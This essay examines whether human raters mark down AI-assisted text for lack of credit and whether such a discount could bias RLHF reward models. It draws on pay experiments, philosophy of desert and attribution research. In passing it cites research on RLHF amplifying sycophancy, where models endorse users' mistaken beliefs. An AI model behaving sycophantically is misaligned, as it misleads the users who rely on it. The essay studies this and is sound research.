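# Do human raters mark down AI-assisted work for lack of credit, and does this bias reward models?

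## Preference labels, reward models and the suspected discount

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits qualities that nobody can reduce to a rule, such as the charm of a poem or the clarity of an explanation. Raters compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward in further training. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents RLHF as one part of a longer process in which the model also imitates written examples and practises on problems whose answers a computer can check.

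Raters' biases can end up in a model trained on their comparisons. Research on pay has found that people pay workers less when they know the workers used AI, partly because they think those workers deserve less credit. Raters who compare texts might mark down AI-assisted texts for the same reason, and a model that learns from their choices might learn to do so too.

### From one choice to a trained model

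A rater sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Lambert's *Lecture 8* gives the example of a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, which two chatbots answered in February 2025. Neither poem can be correct or incorrect, so the rater picks the one they like more. The record of that choice is a preference label.

Commercial labelling is more elaborate. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset from the chip company NVIDIA with over 40,000 comparisons of responses by 17 language models. Three to five people independently rated each pair on a scale from one response being much better to the other being much better, and explained their rating in a sentence or two. Their guidelines covered correctness, clarity, overall helpfulness, complexity of language and wordiness. The researchers averaged the three ratings that agreed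 most and discarded pairs on which even those three were far apart. Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI-generated preference data in the newest models is unknown, so it is hard to tell how much they depend on human labels of this kind.

A label compares responses, so the winning one can still be bad. If both answers to a question are wrong, the rater picks the less wrong one. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose, without data so far, that stress on raters may distort labels. They argue that a label records a judgement made under particular conditions and does not measure quality directly. If so, labels could also reflect considerations unrelated to the text.

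The reward model is usually a language model with a modified final layer, so that it takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, the score. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of response A beating response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

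Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 raters in 100 will choose A. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction. The difference is called the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the chance that A wins. When p is 0.73, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 and their natural logarithm is about 1.

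Training reverses this calculation, using the raters' known choices to find the scores. For each label, developers compute a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Adjusting the model to lower the average penalty raises the scores of chosen responses and lowers those of rejected ones. If 73% of raters prefer A, the average penalty is smallest when A's score is 1 higher than B's.

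The finished reward model can steer a language model in two main ways. The simpler is best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes several answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The other is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used reinforcement learning, and much later work followed its approach. About 40 contractors labelled the data, ranking four to nine responses to a prompt at a time, and the training penalised the model for drifting too far from its starting version.

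Small differences in score matter a good deal at this stage. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give the ideal result of such training, in which each response's original probability is multiplied by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescaled so that the total is 1. Here $r$ is the score and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours high scores. If $\beta$ is 1 and the model originally wrote the two responses above equally often, after training it would write A about 2.7 times as often as B.

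### The suspicion and its four links

In *The AI Penalization Effect*, Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025) found that people cut the pay of workers who used AI, and traced the cut to a belief that those workers deserved less credit. A rater comparing two responses might similarly reject one that seems to owe a lot to AI because they feel nobody really earned it. This would be a credit discount, which means judging the same work lower because its maker seems to deserve less credit for it. The label records only which response won, so training on many such labels gives a reward model no way to separate a lack of credit from lower quality. The model may then score similar texts lower, as if they were worse.

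For that to happen, four things have to be true:

1. The rater believes that one of the two responses involved more AI help than the other.
2. That belief changes which response the rater picks.
3. It does so because of credit, and not for some other reason.
4. Something in the text goes along with the belief, so that a reward model can pick up the change.

Ordinary labelling may well not pass a discount for AI authorship on to the reward model. Wang and colleagues told their raters that the two responses came from different AI models. A rater who marks text down for being written by AI would then mark both responses down equally, and the discount cancels out when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. If scores of 1.5 and 0.5 both fall by 0.4, the difference is still 1. Shapira and colleagues make the equivalent point about sycophancy, the tendency of models to endorse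 a user's mistaken beliefs. They argue that raters' preference for agreement can create a gap between agreeing and correcting responses only through comparisons of one kind with the other. The comparison that matters for credit is a mixed pair, in which the rater believes that one response was made with AI and the other without it, or with clearly less of it. Such pairs could come from a dataset that compares human answers with AI ones, or from a blind comparison, where the rater is told nothing about who or what produced either text and guesses from the wording.

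A rater who has such a belief might still put authorship aside when told to judge correctness and clarity. Readers often don't, at least when they are told who wrote the text. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, asked 556 people which of two passages, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau and one by the language model GPT-4, better matched a given literary style. With truthful authorship labels, people chose the GPT-4 passage 47.8% of the time. When the labels were swapped, so that GPT-4's passage was labeled as human, they chose it 61.5% of the time. An explicit label is a much clearer cue than anything a rater could pick up from prose style.

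Most of the evidence is ambiguous about the motive. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers who had themselves been judged for using AI played the role of a human-resources manager and ranked other workers' profiles. Accuracy counted most, but a profile with accuracy ten percentage points lower could still rank higher if the worker had relied less on AI. Doubts about whether the answers were right can hardly explain this, because the evaluators could see the accuracy figures.

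Lack of credit may not explain the discount. Reif (2024) reports that observers infer low competence and low motivation from AI use, and an evaluator who wants a capable employee might mark someone down for those reasons alone. The evaluator would then be guessing what the person can do rather than judging what they deserve, even if both led to the same ranking.

A reward model receives the prompt and the response but not what the rater believed, so it can learn to discount AI-assisted work only from features of the text. If an interface tagged responses as "AI-assisted" at random, raters might well choose against the tag, but it would fall on good and bad, plain and ornate writing alike. Nothing in the text would predict the tag, so the only effect would be noisier labels. If raters instead infer AI assistance from the text itself, say from a stock phrase or a very regular layout, the model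 can learn to mark those features down. This has precedents, since Lambert lists a taste for long answers and for certain formatting among the rater biases that can pass into trained models. It also matters whether raters lean the same way because, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, effects that vary independently around a stable preference tend to average out as labels accumulate, while a persistent shift in one direction remains.

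### Other reasons to choose against AI text

At least three other motives could lead a rater to the same choice.

A rater makes a quality inference when they take AI use as a sign that the work is worse. For example, a rater comparing two summaries of a court case might suspect that a chatbot wrote one, expect it to contain an invented citation, and pick the other without checking. The rater's expectation is a prediction about the text, and it can be right or wrong.

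Writing feels inauthentic when it seems that nobody meant the words. A rater may find no fault with any sentence of a condolence letter and still find it hollow because no one behind it was sorry. Authenticity is easily confused with credit for effort, but a grieving friend's hasty note is authentic even though it took almost no effort. Whether a text is called authentic can also depend on its label. When Haverals and Martin had AI models act as judges, the models called the same dialect feature "authentic" under a human label and "exaggerated" under an AI label. The study's human participants gave only choices, not reasons, so we can't tell whether they reasoned the same way.

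The last motive is dislike of a style associated with AI. A rater who has read hundreds of chatbot answers may be sick of openings that compliment the user on the question. That rater would reject the same opening from a human writer, so cutting it would help but changing the authorship label would not.

Some of these motives have a stronger claim than others to influence the label. Suppose that one in five of the summaries that look AI-written contains an invented citation, against one in twenty of the others. A rater who can't check the citations is then right to prefer the others, and the label carries information about quality. But judging by appearance also penalises the four sound summaries along with the faulty one, goes out of date as models improve, and should give way once a rater can look the citation up, as Wang and colleagues encouraged their raters to do with a search engine.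 Dislike of a style has a decent claim too, since Lambert describes training on preferences as largely a matter of style and of tastes that are hard to quantify. The claim of authenticity probably depends on the task, and is stronger for a condolence letter than for a recipe.

The case for including a credit discount in preference labels is much weaker. Someone who asks a chatbot for a summary gets the same summary whoever deserves the credit, although one could object that labels should record every preference people have, including one for text that somebody earned. During training, a language model writes every response that the reward model scores, so no response can be more earned than another. A response can escape the discount only by looking less like AI writing, which does nothing for the user.

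### Three kinds of AI involvement

"Made with AI" covers three situations, and the idea of credit fits them differently.

In the pay experiments, a person does the work with AI help, so there is somebody to credit and the question is how much. *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) is a later version of the same research, with 13 studies and 4,956 participants. It attributes the pay cuts to perceived effort and agency, where agency means being the source of the core intellectual or creative contribution. Workers who made that contribution themselves recovered most of the lost pay. In practice, information about who made it is often missing. Christoph Riedl, one of the researchers, says in The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI* that when workers disclose AI use without explaining how they used it, managers seem to assume the kind of use that reduces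 the workers' agency.

A text written wholly by AI has no such worker. Somebody typed the prompt and engineers built the model, but no person composed the sentences. GPT-4's passages in the Queneau experiment were wholly AI-written, while the competing passage had a famous author with a clear claim to credit. Most preference data for language models also consists of wholly AI-written text, but usually on both sides of the comparison.

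Raters may also compare responses where the model used tools, such as a search engine or a program it wrote and ran. For example, the same model may work out a sum step by step in one response and use a calculator in the other. A rater could feel that the calculator answer was less earned, or could just as well trust it more, which would be a quality inference in favour of the tool. The dataset of Wang and colleagues can't be used to determine which reaction is more common, because its guidelines instructed raters to skip tasks that required internet access or work with files on the model's computer.

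## What theories of desert and credit predict

A manager who thinks a worker has earned less credit is judging desert, the philosophers' word for what someone deserves. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert*, such judgements have three parts: somebody who deserves something (S), what they deserve (M), and the fact about them that makes them deserve it (B), which philosophers call the desert basis. The philosopher Joel Feinberg's 1970 examples include a student (S) who deserves a high grade (M) for having written a good paper (B), and an athlete who deserves a prize for excelling in a competition.

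Desert differs from entitlement, which comes from rules or contracts. If a copywriter's contract promises $50 per advert, she is entitled to $50 whether or not she used AI, though her manager may think she deserves less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* explains that Feinberg also suggested people most basically deserve an attitude, such as approval or disapproval, and that grades or prizes are ways of expressing it. If so, a credit discount needn't involve money. A rater who disapproves of how somebody produced a text could express that by choosing the other one.

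### Effort and contribution

Philosophers disagree about which facts can be desert bases. Some accounts stress effort towards a worthwhile goal, while others stress performance, which in a company can mean how much someone contributed. People may agree that an employee who is hard-working, productive, loyal and short of money deserves a raise, and still disagree about which of those facts makes the raise deserved.

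AI lets people make the same contribution with less effort. Suppose Ana writes an advert without AI in an hour, and Ben produces an identical one with AI in five minutes. Their employer has $65 to share between them and follows Aristotle's principle that shares should be proportional to whatever makes people deserving. If effort makes them deserving, and is measured in minutes, Ana gets $60 and Ben gets $5. If the advert's value to the company makes them deserving, they get $32.50 each.

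Contribution can also mean how much of the advert each person supplied, in which case Ben's contribution depends on how he used the AI. He supplied nearly as much as Ana if he thought of the slogan and the AI tidied the wording, but almost nothing if he typed a one-line request and pasted in the result.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Michael Boylan raises the same problem. One person receives a puzzle that is already 80% complete and finishes it. Another starts from scratch and completes 80%. Boylan questions the common view that the finisher deserves the credit, since he did nothing to get the puzzle to 80%. Someone who touches up an AI draft is in much the same position. An employer who looks only at the finished adverts will reward him, but one who considers what he did himself may not.

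### Losing credit but keeping the blame

In *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry*, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argue that people who use AI find it harder to earn credit but no easier to escape blame. Their core argument, which one of them quotes on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2023), is that deserving credit for a good outcome requires some effort, talent or sacrifice, while carelessness is enough to deserve blame for a bad one. Because generative AI lets people produce good text with little effort or talent, it raises the standard for credit but not for blame. Someone who publishes an AI-written leaflet on medicines without checking it deserves blame if a dose is wrong, but not much credit if every dose is right.

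The argument applies only to text that took little skill or effort. Someone who spends a week directing a model, checking its facts and throwing out bad drafts has met the condition for credit. An observer who knows only that the text was "made with AI" can't tell how much skill or effort the user put in.

The same group tested how the public assigns credit and blame in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024), which analysed answers from 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore. Each participant read about a character, Robin, who publishes a blog post after skimming it. Robin either writes the post by hand using information from the internet, generates it with an ordinary language model, or generates it with a personalised model trained further on Robin's earlier writing. The post turns out to be either helpful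 to many people or full of harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

The table gives the change in points compared with writing by hand. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Country | Credit, ordinary model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, ordinary model | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5* | −4.2 | +11.4* | +13.2* |
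| United States | −24.7* | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8* | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

Singapore is missing because a programming error showed information about language models to the participants there who were meant to read about handwritten posts. The other Singaporean participants gave Robin 17.6 points more credit for using the personalised model than for using the ordinary one. British and American participants also gave significantly more credit for the personalised model, but Chinese participants did not.

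These results fit the predicted asymmetry fairly well. Robin got less credit for using an ordinary model in all three countries, but no less blame in any of them. The British participants even blamed Robin more for using AI, which the researchers had not expected and could not explain.

The results for the personalised model are hard to explain by effort on the new blog post alone. Training a model on old posts needn't add any work on the new one, yet using the personalised model restored most of the lost credit in Britain and the United States. Some participants explained that the output was based on Robin's own work. They may have been rewarding past effort or treating the ideas as Robin's. Earp and colleagues say their data can't separate credit for effort from credit for creativity.

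The study shows that AI use can lower the credit people give, but it doesn't show that people like a text less when AI was used. The researchers told participants whether the post was helpful and never asked them to judge its quality or choose between two posts. They collected answers between July and September 2023, when they still had to explain to participants what ChatGPT was. Attitudes may have changed since then.

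### How people divide credit

Part of the lost credit may come from the way people explain events in general. People give a cause less weight when other plausible causes are present, which the psychologist Harold Kelley called the discounting principle. For example, full marks on an easy exam are weak evidence of a student's ability, because the easiness of the exam could explain them. *The processes of causal attribution* (Kelley, 1973) brought together his work on how people explain events. The principle predicts that an observer will give less weight to Ben's ability as a cause of his advert, because the AI could have produced the advert without it.

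According to Kelley's related augmentation principle, when a result occurs despite something that should have prevented it, people give more weight to the remaining causes. A worker who turns a hopeless AI draft into a good article should therefore gain credit.

People don't always discount this way. In *When discounting fails*, Rosenfield and Stephan (1977) showed students a video of a man called Bob insulting another member of a discussion group. The students had first read about Bob's character and about whether the group approved of expressing hostility. If they were discounting, they should have blamed Bob's aggressive nature less when the whole group approved than when only a majority did. But among students who had read that Bob was only mildly aggressive, the average rating of his aggressiveness as a cause rose from 7.1 to 7.6, on a scale up to 11. Among those who had read that he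 was strongly aggressive, it fell from 9.1 to 8.6. Neither the discounting effect nor the augmenting effect was significant.

The researchers suspected that giving students information about both causes had fixed their view of each one. In a second experiment they gave students information about only one cause, and concluded that people may discount only causes they know nothing about beforehand. The study was about aggression, not writing, but if the finding carries over, observers should discount a worker's contribution most when they know the worker used AI but not what the worker did. Describing the worker's part would then protect some of the credit. This fits Riedl's remark that managers seem to assume the worst kind of AI use when workers disclose it without details.

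*Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025) asked 155 employees of a large technology company how they would divide authorship of a text they had written at work with a partner. The partner was a colleague for half of them and an AI system for the other half. The researchers scored the answers from −3 (the employee is the sole author) through 0 (equal authorship) to +3 (the partner is the sole author).

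The partner received more credit for work on content, such as adding ideas or checking facts (an average of −1.03), than for work on form, such as correcting grammar or adjusting tone (−1.94). The partner's credit also rose steadily with the amount contributed, from a few sentences to the whole text. Who started the contribution made a difference in one case. An AI that wrote a complete text without being asked scored 2.48, while one that wrote it on request scored 1.85.

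AI partners generally got less credit than colleagues for the same contribution. When the partner wrote half the text, a colleague scored −0.16 and an AI −0.67. When the partner wrote all of it, the scores were 2.70 and 2.05. The scale divides a fixed amount of credit between the user and the partner, so any credit the AI loses goes to the user, and the lower scores don't show a penalty for using AI. One participant wanted some authorship of an article that AI had mostly written, because the AI would have produced nothing "without my drive in the process".

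This is compatible with the results about Robin, who lost credit relative to someone working alone. In the workplace survey, people who had an AI write everything kept far less credit than a sole author, but more than people who gave the job to a colleague. He and colleagues suggest that respondents gave themselves more credit because the questions asked them to imagine their own work. Observers judging a stranger might give the AI user less.

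Participants mentioned effort when commenting on human contributors, but nobody mentioned the AI's effort. Other research has found that originality and control also matter. *Who Shaped What?* (2026), a study of image editing with AI, concludes from earlier work that people don't judge creative contributions by the amount of human or AI activity alone. If raters reason about credit this way, their discount should be small for a text that AI only proofread and large for one it wrote from a single request.

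### Effort as a clue to quality

People may also mark down quick work because they expect it to be worse. In *The effort heuristic* (2004), Kruger, Wirtz, Van Boven and Altermatt proposed that people use the effort put into something to estimate its quality. Big Think describes an experiment in which the researchers told people that a poem had taken either 4 or 18 hours to write. Those told 18 hours rated the same poem more highly and valued it at a higher price. An experiment with paintings gave a similar result.

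The evidence for this is weaker than its reputation suggests, particularly for writing. *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited* (Ziano, Yeung and colleagues, 2023) repeated both experiments. The painting result held up. The poem result did not replicate in one online sample, and a revised attempt with another sample gave mixed results.

The effect also depends on what people think good work requires. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, prompted some participants to think that good art takes effort and others to think that it takes talent. Only the first group inferred high quality from high effort. By the same logic, a rater who thinks a good poem takes hours of revision might mark down a quick one, while a rater who thinks a good summary takes knowledge might not care how long it took to write.

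*Is it Worth the Hustle?* found evidence in Germany and Mexico of effort moralisation, the tendency to see hard work as morally good even when it is ineffective. A rater with this attitude could think less of someone for using AI, even if the rater did not expect the text to be any worse. Because that judgment is about the person, it concerns credit rather than quality.

The two reactions often occur together. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, discusses interviews with Chinese journalists who were reluctant to tell colleagues that they used AI, because colleagues might take it as a sign of laziness or weak editorial rigour. A colleague who rates the article lower could be thinking that a lazy journalist deserves less, that weak rigour makes mistakes in the article more likely, or both.

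### What raters should do if credit matters

Suppose a rater compares two product descriptions, one labelled "AI-generated" and the other unlabelled, neither naming a writer. If only persons can deserve things, there is nobody behind the AI text who could deserve less credit, so the label should not lead the rater to mark it down for lack of credit.

People do say that things deserve treatment, for instance that a beautiful ancient city deserves to be preserved, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts such claims. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a narrower reading, in which saying that *Gone with the Wind* deserves its reputation may only be saying how people should judge the film. Some philosophers call this merit, which requires no responsibility and so can belong to an object. A rater who says that the clearer description deserves to win means merit in this sense,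 and how the text was made is irrelevant unless it affected the clarity. Someone could still prize a text for being handmade, as buyers of pottery do, but that preference doesn't depend on anyone having earned anything.

People may also credit the AI itself. Participants in the workplace survey gave it most of the authorship when it wrote the whole text, although the answer scale encouraged them to divide authorship between the person and the AI.

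The unlabelled description is a bigger problem for the prediction, because the rater may imagine that a person wrote it and choose it to reward that person. The AI text would then lose even if the rater thought no less of it. So the prediction of no discount is most likely to hold when the rater imagines no human author for either text, as when a developer says that both responses came from AI models.

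If raters believe that good writing takes effort and that AI text took none, they can mark down an anonymous AI description because they expect it to be worse, even when there is no one to reward. A discount on anonymous text is therefore weak evidence that raters are responding to a lack of credit. It could easily come from this inference about quality, or from another reaction to AI writing, such as a sense that it is inauthentic.

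To separate credit from quality inference, researchers would have to vary what raters know about quality and whether there is a person to credit. Suppose a lawyer confirms that two summaries of a court case, one made with AI and one without, are both accurate, complete and equally clear. Once raters see the lawyer's report, worry about invented citations is no longer a reason to prefer the summary made without AI. If they still prefer it when they know a person produced each summary, but not when there is no person to credit, credit is the better explanation. If the preference disappears once they see the report, it was probably based on inferred quality.

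Waiting time is another way to tell them apart. Suppose two AI systems produce equally good answers, and a rater learns that one ran for ten minutes and the other for ten seconds. Neither answer took more human effort than the other, so that effort gives no reason to prefer one. A rater who takes a longer run as a sign of a better answer may still choose the ten-minute one.

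## Experiments on paying workers who use AI

Experiments on pay always include a worker to credit, and they measure any discount in money. The main series is by Jin Kim, Shane Schweitzer, Christoph Riedl and David De Cremer. Their first version, *People Reduce Workers' Compensation for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), contained 10 studies. A May 2025 revision had 11 studies and 3,846 participants, and the March 2026 version has 13 studies. In every version, people pay workers less for using AI, but the explanation changed from credit in the May 2025 version to effort and agency in the March 2026 version.

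### The size of the cut

In Kim and colleagues' Study 1, 303 people imagined that they ran a small business and had paid graphic designers between $40 and $60 for about an hour's work over the year. A new designer had agreed to make a social media ad. Some participants also read that they had agreed to the designer's request to use an AI system. On average, participants offered $47 without AI and $33 with it, about 30% less.

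The $33 is less than the imaginary employer had paid anyone all year. The low pay can't be a punishment for breaking a rule or hiding something, because the designer had asked permission. It also isn't simply the result of a quicker job, since all participants read that the ad would take about an hour. But they may have doubted that estimate or thought that an hour of work is easier with AI.

In Study 1, the ad didn't exist yet, so participants could also have expected a worse one from AI users. Studies 3 and 4 addressed this by having the work delivered before participants considered a bonus, and AI users still got less. In Study 3, participants read that they were satisfied with the finished ad and that it was as good as others they had recently used, then chose a bonus of up to $50. In Study 4, participants read that they were impressed by a new web page, then considered a bonus of between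 $50 and $150.

Study 6 looked at regular pay instead of pay for single jobs. The imaginary employer had five staff whose productivity had risen slightly, and some participants read that this was mainly due to AI tools the employer had provided. Participants then decided whether to lower, keep or raise pay. They again held the use of AI against the workers, but there is a fair reason to do so here. An employer who buys a delivery driver a faster van can reasonably take credit for some of the extra deliveries.

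Hypothetical offers cost participants nothing, so the last two studies used real bonuses. Study 10 involved 60 gig workers and 140 people acting as managers, and Study 11 had 505 managers. In Study 10, the average bonus was $0.35 with the AI label and $0.65 without it. In Study 11, it was $2.28 with the label and $3.27 without it. The researchers assigned the labels at random, so real differences between the workers can't explain the gap. The managers could still have believed that work with an AI label was worse.

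### Is it credit?

Study 7 repeated the scenario of Study 1 with 303 new participants. After naming a payment, they rated from 1 to 7 how much credit the designer deserved for the ad, how responsible the designer was for it, and how important the designer's role was. The three ratings correlated closely enough that Kim and colleagues combined them into one credit score.

They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate step. The calculation multiplies the drop in credit score caused by AI use by the difference in pay associated with each point of credit among people who read the same thing about AI. For example, if AI use lowered credit by 2 points and each point was associated with $3 of pay, credit would account for $6 of a $10 pay cut. In Study 7, credit accounted for 60% of the cut.

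That figure is meaningful only if credit judgements cause pay decisions, which Study 7 can't establish. The researchers varied AI use at random but only measured credit, and did so after asking about pay. Someone who had just offered $30 might give the designer little credit to make the offer look fair. Someone who expected a poor ad might lower both the pay and the credit. In either case, the calculation would wrongly attribute part of the pay cut to credit.

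The credit score also reflects more than what participants think the designer deserves. If an AI system draws the picture, the designer has a smaller role in making the ad, and a participant can give a lower score for that reason alone.

Study 8 gave 281 participants a scenario in which a web designer agreed to build a page as an extra task and delivered exactly what the employer wanted within three days. Some participants read that the designer had used ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. The scenario also varied whether the company had always paid a $100 bonus for such tasks or the designer's contract promised it. If people cut bonuses because they think the worker deserves less, they should be less willing to do so when the contract entitles the worker to the money anyway.

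Participants held back when the contract fixed the bonus, and the part of the pay cut attributed to lack of credit was about $10 smaller. This estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from $0.37 to $20.49, so the true difference could be close to zero. A contract would also restrain an employer who wanted to pay less for another reason, such as thinking the job was easy. Study 8 is therefore stronger evidence that people cut pay when they feel free to than that they cut it because of credit.

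In the supplement by Kim and colleagues, the credit questions for Study 8 refer to "the graphic designer" and "the ad", although the story was about a web designer and a web page. If participants saw that wording, some may have been unsure what they were rating.

An employer can also pay less for AI-assisted work without believing the worker deserves less. If AI can do much of a job, more people can do that job, and the going rate should fall. This could explain much of the result in Study 1, where participants set a price. It explains the bonuses in Studies 3 and 4 less well, because the work was already finished and a bonus is partly a way to thank the worker.

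### Help from a colleague

Study 9 tested whether people pay less whenever a worker does less of the job personally, in which case human help should lower pay too. The study had 471 participants and three versions of the story, in which the designer worked alone, with an AI system, or with another graphic designer. The average offers were $48.6 when the designer worked alone, $35.3 with AI and $53.6 with the other designer.

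Human help raised pay by $5, while AI help lowered it by about $13. This gap may not mean that people resent AI help in particular. The question was "How much payment would you offer them?", and after a sentence about two designers, "them" could easily mean both. Two people sharing $53.6 would get $26.8 each, less than the designer who used AI. Even participants who meant the money for the first designer may have assumed that the helper would need a share of it, or that two designers would produce a better ad.

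If participants assumed the payment would be shared with the helper, the result is unsurprising, because people pay for human work and only a human helper adds more of it. A cleaner test would tell participants that the employer is paying the helper separately and ask only about the first designer's pay.

### From credit to effort and agency

In March 2026, Kim and colleagues shifted their focus from credit to effort and agency (being the source of the core idea). This was a smaller change than it seems. People are usually thought to deserve credit for their effort and contribution, so someone who sees little of either has reason to give less credit. The 2025 credit score may have been a rough measure of both.

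Still, the new explanation is easier to accept without believing in a credit discount. An employer who is simply buying labour can value effort and agency without any view about who has earned what. For example, a business owner who needs another ad next month has a practical reason to value the designer who thinks of the slogans.

AI users recovered most of the lost pay when they kept creative control of the core task, so people seem to care about which part of the work the AI did. A general dislike of AI or a belief that all AI-assisted work is unreliable would not produce that pattern, because these workers used AI too. The pattern is consistent with people dividing up credit, but also with people thinking that human ideas are better than AI ideas.

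Workers who do the core of the work themselves protect their pay only if the person who sets it knows they did. The Next Web describes the case of Aubrey, who spent over a year on a project to speed up an expensive manufacturing process, with some help from the chatbot Claude. When she presented it, her manager told the room that she had built it in a minute with AI. Her annual review was lukewarm, and her boss admitted that the presentation had counted against her.

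### Paying to take a bonus away

An experiment on punishment avoids two difficulties with the pay studies, because the people making the decisions were not buying anything and knew that the work was perfect. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) first had 143 people count emojis in five increasingly difficult grids, for £0.20 per correct answer. Some had no AI help, while others could press a button to see a correct answer from Google's Gemini.

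A second group of 491 people, broadly representative of the United Kingdom, then looked at the grids and decided whether to reduce the full £1 bonus earned by workers who had got all five right. Each decider had £0.40, and every penny they gave up took five pence off the worker's bonus. Nobody received the lost money. Each person made 13 decisions, covering a worker with no access to AI and workers who had used it on anything from none to all of the grids. One of the 13, picked at random, took effect.

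Deciders destroyed about 10% of the bonus of a worker who had no access to AI, so some of them were willing to cut a worker's bonus even when AI wasn't involved. The table gives the average share destroyed when AI was available, both when deciders knew the worker's real AI use and when they knew only what the worker had reported.

| Grids solved with AI | Real use known | Use reported by worker |
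|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

The rise apparently happened because many deciders felt that a bonus for pressing a button was not properly earned. The workers differed in how they had got their money, but all had perfect scores and had earned the same amount, so neither quality nor envy of the money can explain the rise. The market price of labour can't explain it either. This result is the clearest evidence in the literature on AI users that people will act on a judgement about what others deserve when they gain nothing by it.

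However, deciders paid only about 7p to destroy 36p, and each decision had only a 1 in 13 chance of counting. Many deciders also destroyed less than the average, with half destroying 20% or less of the bonus of a worker who had used AI for everything. Because deciders saw every level of AI use, they may have felt they were supposed to respond to it. Niszczota and Grützner got similar results from the first block of decisions alone, but most people's first block already contained all six levels.

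Counting emojis is an unusual task because workers can contribute little except effort, so someone who lets AI do the counting has contributed almost nothing. A person who has AI draft a report may still have chosen the argument and checked the facts. The researchers warn that the penalty could differ for creative or strategic work.

Deciders who thought AI users were lazy destroyed more of the workers' money (a correlation of 0.43), and those who thought them competent destroyed less (−0.37). As in Study 7, it is hard to know which came first, because people may have called the workers lazy to justify destroying their money. Deciders who regularly used language models themselves increased their punishment less steeply as workers used more AI.

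Workers who reported using no AI lost slightly more pay than workers known not to have used it, presumably because some deciders didn't believe the reports.

### Lazy, incapable or uncaring

*A Costly Co-Pilot?* reports four studies that measured more directly whether people think AI users deserve their outcomes. In these studies, 1,219 people in three countries judged somebody who had completed a task with or without AI. They thought that the AI user deserved the outcome less, had a worse moral character and would be a less attractive partner to cooperate with. Lower perceived effort accounted for all three judgements. This supports the idea that AI users lose credit because they seem to have made less effort, but it also suggests that the loss of credit is part of a wider bad impression. People who think a worker is lazy may rate that worker lower on any question.

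Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) studied how people judge the competence and motivation of workers who use AI, in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*. They ran four experiments with 4,439 people and registered their methods and hypotheses in advance. Dolan (2025) describes the designs in *People who use AI may pay a social price*. In one experiment, 1,215 people read about employees who had help from AI, help from a coworker or no help. Participants rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than the other two groups. The employee's age, gender and occupation made no difference.

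This result helps explain Study 9, because nobody had to pay the helper here and people still thought worse of someone helped by AI than of someone helped by a colleague. So AI help does seem to carry a stigma that human help doesn't, at least for a worker's reputation.

A hiring experiment in the same series gave participants a reason to be accurate by tying their pay to the performance of the candidate they chose. 801 people did a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Then 1,718 others, acting as hiring managers, chose between a candidate who used AI every day and one who never did, knowing how their pay would be set. Managers who didn't use AI tended to choose the candidate who never used it, while managers who used it often were more likely to choose the daily user.

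In the last experiment, 1,006 people judged how well candidates would suit either a manual task, such as writing notes by hand, or a digital one, such as sending personalised emails. The penalty for using AI disappeared for the digital task, where judges rated AI users slightly more suitable. The judges seem to have been predicting performance. If they had been thinking about credit, they should have rated AI users lowest for the emails, where AI could do the most work.

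*Barriers to AI Adoption* is open to a similar interpretation, even though its evaluators could see how accurate each worker had been. David Almog hired 450 freelancers on Upwork to classify blurry pictures. After each answer, they saw a suggestion from an AI system that was right 85% of the time, and they could switch to it. Later, 93 of them scored 20 fellow workers from 0 to 100. Each percentage point of accuracy raised a worker's score by about 1 point, and each percentage point of AI reliance lowered it by 0.36. If two workers were both 80% accurate, one who had switched to the AI's answer 60% of the time would score 18 points lower than one who had switched 10% of the time. Of the 93 evaluators, 69 clearly marked workers down for relying on AI, and only one clearly did the opposite.

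The evaluators earned more if the worker they ended up with did well in a second round. They may have thought that someone who reached 80% with little help was more skilled than someone who reached 80% by following the AI, and so would do better in that round. Such a belief about ability needn't involve credit.

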